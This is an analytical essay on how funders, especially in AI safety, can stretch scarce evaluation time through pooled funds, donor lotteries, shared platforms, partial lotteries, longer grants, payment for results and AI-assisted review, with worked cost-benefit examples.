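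In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and use one process to award grants. Nuclear funders did this with the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the first open call attracted nearly 500 applications, from which the consortium chose 12 projects to share $5.44 million. If each application took 20 hours to write, applicants spent about 10,000 hours in total, or over 800 for each grant awarded. The low success rate could mean that many good nuclear projects lack money, or that an open call attracts many weak ones. The consortium could help settle this by publishing how many projects it would have funded with twice the budget.

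The Alignment Project, the British government's pooled research fund, reduced the work of applying by asking for full applications only from a shortlist. It received more than 800 initial applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI. Most unsuccessful applicants never had to write a full application, and 59 percent of those shortlisted received funding.

When five donors pool their funds, they don't add evaluators, but they no longer pay five people to check the same facts. However, applicants then have one chance instead of five to find someone who sees the point of their work. Pooling is therefore worthwhile in a field short of evaluators' time, but not in one whose funders already think alike. Advisers such as Longview have the same advantage and drawback. Its 13 people can serve many donors who would never have hired a team that size themselves,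 but the more those donors trust them, the more funding depends on the judgment of the same 13 people.

### Donor lotteries

Small donors face a version of the same problem. Someone with $5,000 to give can't sensibly spend 60 hours investigating where it should go. In a donor lottery, many people pay into a pot, and one winner decides where all of it goes. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution.

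If 20 people each pay $5,000 into a lottery, each has a 5 percent chance of directing the full $100,000. On average, each still directs $5,000. Suppose 60 hours of research would make a donation do 30 percent more good. For a donor with $5,000, that improvement is worth $1,500, or $25 an hour. For the lottery winner, it is worth $30,000, or $500 an hour. The other 19 people don't need to do any research.

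A donor lottery adds useful evaluation only if the winner researches where to give. A winner who gives the pot to the best-known fund saves everyone time but finds nothing new. If the winner is a teacher or a biologist who looks where professional grantmakers don't, the field gains an independent opinion, though it may lose the 19 opinions that the other donors would have acted on. Donors in effective altruism have run such lotteries since 2016. The lotteries have stayed small compared with the large funders, and nobody seems to have checked whether winners choose better than they would have with their own $5,000.

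### Shared platforms

Applicants often send the same information to five funders on five forms, and each funder checks it separately. Grantmaking.ai is a public database meant to put that information in one place. AI safety projects can describe their work and say how much money they need, and reviewers can publish their opinions. Its founders planned to test it with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. If ten funders each spend five hours per group gathering basic facts about the same 100 groups, they use 5,000 hours in total, and a good database could save most of that. The reviewers matter more than the database, because funders can't judge the quality of a project's work from basic facts alone.

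Lightcone Commons also organises the decisions. It uses a form of the S-process with many funders, and it planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round and repeat the process every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one has $2 million and the other $1 million, the first pays two thirds of the part they both want to fund. In the example of Ana and Ben, Ana would gain less by hiding her interest in the course, because she would pay only half of the $100,000 if she were honest.

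Habryka tells funders to expect about 10 hours of work if they need to decide which evaluators to trust, and around 50 if they want to choose projects themselves. A donor who brings an evaluator may need only two or three hours. That answers Reich's trilemma quite well for the donor. The evaluators can ignore applications outside their subjects, which should spare them the overload of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, but a project outside everyone's subject may go unread.

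Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3 percent. Someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000, which could pay for several weeks of careful work. But an evaluator who recommends a $20,000 grant earns $400, and one who advises donors to wait for better projects earns nothing. Habryka believes many of the most effective grants are small, but the fee gives evaluators a reason to focus on large ones. Paying evaluators by the hour, or setting a minimum fee for each serious investigation, would give them more reason to consider small grants.

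The platform also encourages evaluators to share their assessments and debate them. This can expose a factual mistake before an applicant loses a grant because of it. It can also lead everyone to copy the most confident person in the discussion, in which case seven evaluators provide little more protection against mistakes than one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules let recommenders publish both their initial and final values. If enough of them did, researchers could measure how much discussion makes their opinions converge and examine whether the projects that lost support deserved to.

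## Spending less evaluation on each grant

New staff, regrantors and temporary evaluators all add evaluation hours, which the field is short of. Funders can also spend fewer hours on each grant and accept that they will make more mistakes.

### When to stop investigating

A grantmaker should stop investigating a grant when the next hour would do more good if spent on another. Further investigation is useful only if it could change the decision.

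Suppose a $100,000 grant is equally likely to produce $200,000 of value or nothing. A funder that makes such grants without evaluating them gains $100,000 half the time and loses $100,000 the other half, so it breaks even on average. A funder that knew the outcome in advance would make only the good grants, for an average gain of $50,000 per application. If an hour of the evaluator's time produces $10,000 of value on other cases, evaluating an application is worth at most five hours, even if it would reveal the outcome with certainty.

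Real investigations don't bring perfect knowledge, and the first hours usually teach the most. With invented figures for how quickly a grantmaker learns:

| Hours spent | Chance of the right decision | Average gain | Gain minus $10,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 75 percent | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 87 percent | $37,000 | $17,000 |
| 3 | 92 percent | $42,000 | $12,000 |

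The grantmaker should stop after two hours and accept being wrong 13 percent of the time, although a third hour would improve the decision.

The limit on evaluation time rises with the size of the grant. A $10 million grant with the same odds could justify up to 500 hours. The limit falls when the answer is already fairly clear. If a known group has a 90 percent chance of success with $100,000, funding it without evaluation gains $80,000 on average, and funding it with perfect knowledge of the outcome gains $90,000. The $10,000 difference justifies at most an hour of evaluation.

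### Fast Grants

Patrick Collison, the chief executive of Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen came up with Fast Grants in a five-minute call in March 2020, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). They wanted to get money to scientists studying COVID-19 within days. In a 2021 review published by Future, the founders say they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants in 2020.

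The form took applicants less than half an hour, and the first winners heard back within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks. The founders contrast this with 200 to 600 days at the US National Institutes of Health. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, aims to decide on researcher-initiated bids in 90 days, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

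Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, assessed more than 6,000 applications between them, each working perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That is an average of four to eight minutes of reviewer time per application, even though at least three people read every winning one.

Reviews could be this quick partly because applicants had to be scientists who ran their own research programmes and were already working on COVID-19. Universities had in effect done much of the vetting. The founders had hoped to find good work outside the most famous institutions, and their scoring ignored an institution's reputation, but a large fraction of the grants still went to people at the top twenty institutions. An AI safety funder that copied the eligibility rule would exclude most newcomers.

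In a survey of recipients, 64 percent said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32 percent said the grant sped up their work by a few months. The founders suspect that most of the first group would have found money eventually, and they guess that some important work happened about six months sooner. They doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions. They could have tested this by having a second group of reviewers each spend several hours on a random sample.

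Reviewers didn't have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that at least one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested a similar idea on 10,625 papers that a computer-science conference had rejected. The papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those that one reviewer liked much more than the others did. Choosing papers by one reviewer's strong support worked about as well as a lottery. The result is a reason to doubt that a lone supporter usually knows something the others have missed, although finished papers aren't funding proposals and citations are a narrow measure.

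### Lotteries among fundable applications

In a partial lottery, evaluators reject the weak applications and choose among the rest at random. They don't have to rank the good applications, which is the least reliable part of their work.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used such a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for unconventional health research. Three panel members read a six-page anonymous application and vote on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field. Applications with at least two yes votes enter the draw. Panels still did most of the selecting. They rejected 308 of the 394 applications up to 2019, and 56 of the other 86 received money, according to Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. In 2016 and 2018 the council funded everything its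 panels approved.

The lottery also saved applicants little work. In a survey, 75 percent said it made no difference to the time they spent preparing, probably because they still had to convince a panel.

Random selection makes it possible to measure what a grant achieves. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers from the New Zealand scheme for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers, but the plausible range ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have reduced output by a third or raised it by more than a third. Halving the width of that range would take roughly four times as many researchers.

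The British Academy introduced a lottery in 2022 for its small grants in the humanities and social sciences, which pay up to £10,000. About 60 percent of applicants pass a quality check and enter the draw. The number of applicants has risen by about 70 percent, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), and their backgrounds have changed:

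| Share, in percent | Before the lottery | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from Asian or Asian British researchers | 13 | 19 |
| Awards to Asian or Asian British researchers | 11 | 17 |
| Applications from Black or Black British researchers | 3 | 4 |
| Awards to Black or Black British researchers | 2 | 3 |
| Awards outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85 | 87 |

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the scheme that adopted a lottery with two fellowships and found about 500 additional applicants a year after the change, with an especially large rise among Asian researchers. Asian researchers' share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications both before and after the change, so the lottery seems to have increased diversity mainly by changing who applied.

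With 70 percent more applications, the academy's assessors save time overall only if each check takes at least 41 percent less time than a full review did. If the number of awards stays the same, each applicant's chance of success falls by 41 percent.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only between proposals when its evaluators can't rank one above another. In one round in 2021, this affected 9 of 278 proposals, according to the foundation's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. Drawing lots saves hardly any reviewing, because evaluators assess every proposal first. But the foundation tells applicants who lose that a draw decided their case, so they learn how close they came to getting funded.

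*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a funder that draws lots among all proposals above a threshold may fund a weaker proposal over a clearly stronger one. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany reduced this risk in its scheme for unusual research by having a jury choose 15 to 20 projects, then drawing the same number from a drum containing all the eligible ones. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60 percent of the projects in each group led to publications. The equal rates are reassuring, but they don't show whether the jury found more of the exceptional projects.

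Another German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, holds its lottery before any review. In 2024 it received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500, and funded 152 after reviewing their full proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) estimates that applying and reviewing cost €4.2 million worth of people's time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone likely to write a full proposal had done so. Women's share of awards rose from 38 to 47 percent, but the comparison is with an earlier first-come, first-served scheme, not with ordinary review.

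An early lottery would be a poor fit for AI safety. The German lottery eliminated more than 90 percent of applicants, and a funder that used one like it would lose the same share of the few exceptional projects it expects to produce most of its impact. A lottery among only borderline cases would lose far fewer of them.

### Quick renewals and longer grants

A renewal needs less investigation because the funder already knows the group. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* expected renewals for well-known groups to involve little more than reading their plans and signing off. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some renewals are very quick, but others take longer because staff help grantees with strategy and hiring. For example, one of the grantmaker's colleagues had worked with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent problems in information security.

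Very large renewals deserve a full investigation even when the group is good. Suppose an investigation of Redwood Research's $36.6 million grant had a 5 percent chance of finding that half the money would be wasted. Avoiding that waste would be worth $915,000 on average, enough to justify about 91 hours of investigation at $10,000 an hour.

Funders can also renew grants less often. Suppose a group receives $1 million a year, and each year there is a 10 percent chance that it deteriorates so badly that further money does no good. A three-year grant avoids two renewals, which take 20 hours each. On average it also wastes $100,000 in the second year and $190,000 in the third, which annual reviews would save if they caught every failure. The reviews would therefore save about $7,250 an hour, less than the $10,000 an hour the grantmaker could produce elsewhere, so the longer grant is better. For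 a group that gets $5 million a year, the reviews would save $36,250 an hour and be well worth doing.

Longer grants wouldn't free up much time across the field. In the invented example of 140 organisations, moving from annual to three-year renewals would save grantmakers about 1,870 hours a year, or 3 percent of their capacity.

The benefit to grantees may be larger, especially if the money is unrestricted. In the Fast Grants survey, 78 percent of recipients said they would change their research a lot if they could spend their existing funding freely, and 44 percent said they would pursue more ideas that others thought unlikely to work, though these are only intentions. Wang cites a 2011 study by Azoulay and colleagues, which examined a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period, as the clearest evidence that a funding rule can produce more exceptional work.

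### Small automatic grants and payment after results

A funder can give small sums to everyone who meets a simple rule, or to a random selection of them. The Volkswagen Foundation entered anyone who had reviewed for it within a year into a draw for €10,000 of research money. The first draw had 261 names and 25 winners, according to the foundation's *Another 10,000 euros for reviewers!*. An AI safety funder could use the same idea to reward experts who evaluate proposals.

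The funder could also offer $5,000 to every graduate of a good training programme who wants to continue in the field. At the odds in the first example, each of these grants would justify at most 15 minutes of investigation. The programme's admissions staff would then choose who gets the money, so the funder would have to trust their judgement. Manifund lists pending grants of about $10,000 to $35,000 from the new platform grantmaking.ai, and the same odds would justify only 30 to 105 minutes on each.

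A funder that pays for results evaluates a project after it is finished. Suppose the funder promises $200,000 for a success, and the project costs $100,000. An investor who thinks the project has a 70 percent chance of success pays for it now and expects to receive $140,000 on average. The funder never has to examine the failures, and people who know more than the funder have a reason to use what they know. But the funder still has to judge the successes, and applicants without savings must find an investor.

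Scott Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold have tried this with forecasting grants, according to the wiki page *Open Philanthropy*. Manifold then set up a market where entrants in an AI essay contest with a $50,000 first prize could sell the right to any winnings in advance.

Payment after results is dangerous when a project could do serious harm. If the project above were equally likely to do $200,000 of good or $1 million of damage, it would do $400,000 of harm on average. An investor would still find it as attractive as a harmless project with the same chance of success, because the funder can't charge the investor for the damage.

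### Review with help from AI

The La Caixa Foundation in Spain has used an AI model to help reject applications. The model flagged about one in six applications to a biomedical call, and two people checked each of them, according to Science|Business. The foundation rejects an application at this stage only if both people agree with the model, and every other application gets three detailed reviews (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*). Even if both people always agreed with the model, the foundation would avoid only about 17 percent of its detailed reviews, and it would have to add the quick checks.

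*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scores with human ones on 2,267 British applications. The correlation between the best model's ranking and an individual reviewer's averaged 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between two reviewers. The gap was much wider on the final panels, where the model's correlation with a panellist was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between two panellists. These results probably understate what AI can do now, because the researchers had to use medium-sized models that ran offline, far weaker than the best available in 2026, and the models were given only two sections of each application.

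In a smaller test on 142 Swedish applications from 1994, Sandström and Thelwall found that the same model's scores matched the experts' better when it was given only titles and summaries than when it was given the full proposals. Its scores may have depended more on topic and style than on the details of the plan. If so, applicants could exploit this.

Other funders have AI prepare the evidence and leave the judgement to people. Fast Forward's *Robots Dating Robots* reports that two models often reached opposite verdicts on the same proposal, each with sound reasons, so staff used them to find points worth checking. Wagh and Hanna report that in a trial at MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs, AI was most reliable at screening applications against objective criteria. *SAGE* (2026) presents a system that checks an application against 228 detailed points and drafts a review for an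 expert to verify. FutureSearch publishes AI forecasts of what AI safety groups would achieve with different amounts of money. Funders can later compare these forecasts with the results.

Coefficient Giving's staff have built similar tools. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes one that gathers information about a grant and drafts the write-up, and another that makes rough cost-effectiveness estimates. A biosecurity researcher at the organization reports working 5 to 10 times faster. Webster, whose job is to help colleagues use AI, warns that AI still makes mistakes and can make people feel faster when they are only producing more text.

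A large speed-up on one task doesn't speed up the whole investigation as much. If gathering documents takes 20 of an investigation's 60 hours and AI makes that part five times faster, the total falls to 44 hours, and the grantmaker can do 36 percent more investigations in the same time. AI would also have to help with interviews, references and the final judgement to save more time.

Applicants use AI too. According to Bulla and Mikula, the share of proposals falling below a large European fellowship scheme's quality threshold has dropped from about 20 percent to about 5 percent as AI use has spread. A lottery among everyone who passed such a threshold would include almost every applicant. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, say it isn't yet possible to pinpoint how much AI is responsible for changes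 in the number and quality of applications. Either way, polished writing is becoming weaker evidence of a good project.

UKRI plans to interview applicants for higher-risk awards and to let its staff reject some applications early. It will also compare AI judgements with its past decisions. This comparison will measure agreement rather than accuracy, so an AI that marked down novel ideas as reviewers do would score well.

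### The dispute over rigour

A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's 2026 recruitment post asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standard of investigation instead of hiring more grantmakers. The commenter had the impression that its staff spent a lot of time forming their own detailed views about each grant. Another commenter replied that AI safety funders already seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, but stressed that this was subjective. Nobody has published the hours per grant that would confirm it.

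The questioner guessed that Coefficient would say active grantmaking produces much better grants, and Muehlhauser mainly wants new staff for that work. Suppose a grantmaker spends 400 of 1,200 investigation hours on incoming applications. Halving the time per application would free 200 hours, so six grantmakers would together save one grantmaker's worth of investigation time. That would be useful, but it wouldn't replace a hiring round.

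A third commenter thought AI grantmaking needed care because Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. That grant was for $30 million and came with a board seat, so its history is a poor reason to spend weeks evaluating a grant for a $50,000 salary.

Coefficient could probably investigate small grants less without losing much, but it would have to accept weaker evidence for them. If it still wanted to be as sure of every grant as before, it would rely more on track records and reject more newcomers.

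### Where lighter review is safest

Lighter review is safest for small grants that can do little damage, such as travel to a conference, a training course, or a few months' salary for technical research with no dangerous applications. It also suits small renewals for groups whose results are easy to see. Martina Röbbecke, who studied the Volkswagen Foundation's lottery, still considers peer review indispensable for expensive projects.

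Biosecurity research that could help someone build a weapon needs a specialist's attention even when the grant is small. Advocacy can also damage other groups' work. In the first example, a two-hour review gained an average of $37,000 per application, so one project that did $5 million of damage would cancel the gains from reviewing about 135 applications. Funders could briefly check every proposal for potential serious harm and send doubtful cases to an expert before deciding how closely to examine each proposal's merits.

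Fraud is easier to limit. If 10 percent of recipients of a $5,000 grant did nothing with the money, the funder would lose an average of $500 per grant, which is worth about three minutes of an evaluator's time. Automating the checks would make sense, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy describes foundations that already use an AI tool to examine applicants' finances. The tool won't catch someone who has good accounts but never does the work, so a funder could pay in instalments. The funder should also watch whether the fraud rate rises as word spreads that nobody looks closely.

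A quick grant can also mislead other funders. Scott Alexander reported that several projects he had supported later got much bigger grants from the FTX Future Fund, and he hoped his support had helped to validate them. If a later funder assumes that an earlier one investigated properly, a mistaken $20,000 grant can lead to a mistaken $2 million grant. A funder that spent 30 minutes evaluating a grant should say so when announcing it.

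Shorter reviews leave fewer notes to learn from, but funders could use some of the time they save to study the results. They could fully investigate a random 5 percent of their quick grants a year later. When they choose between borderline applications by lottery, they could also track both the applicants who were funded and those who weren't.
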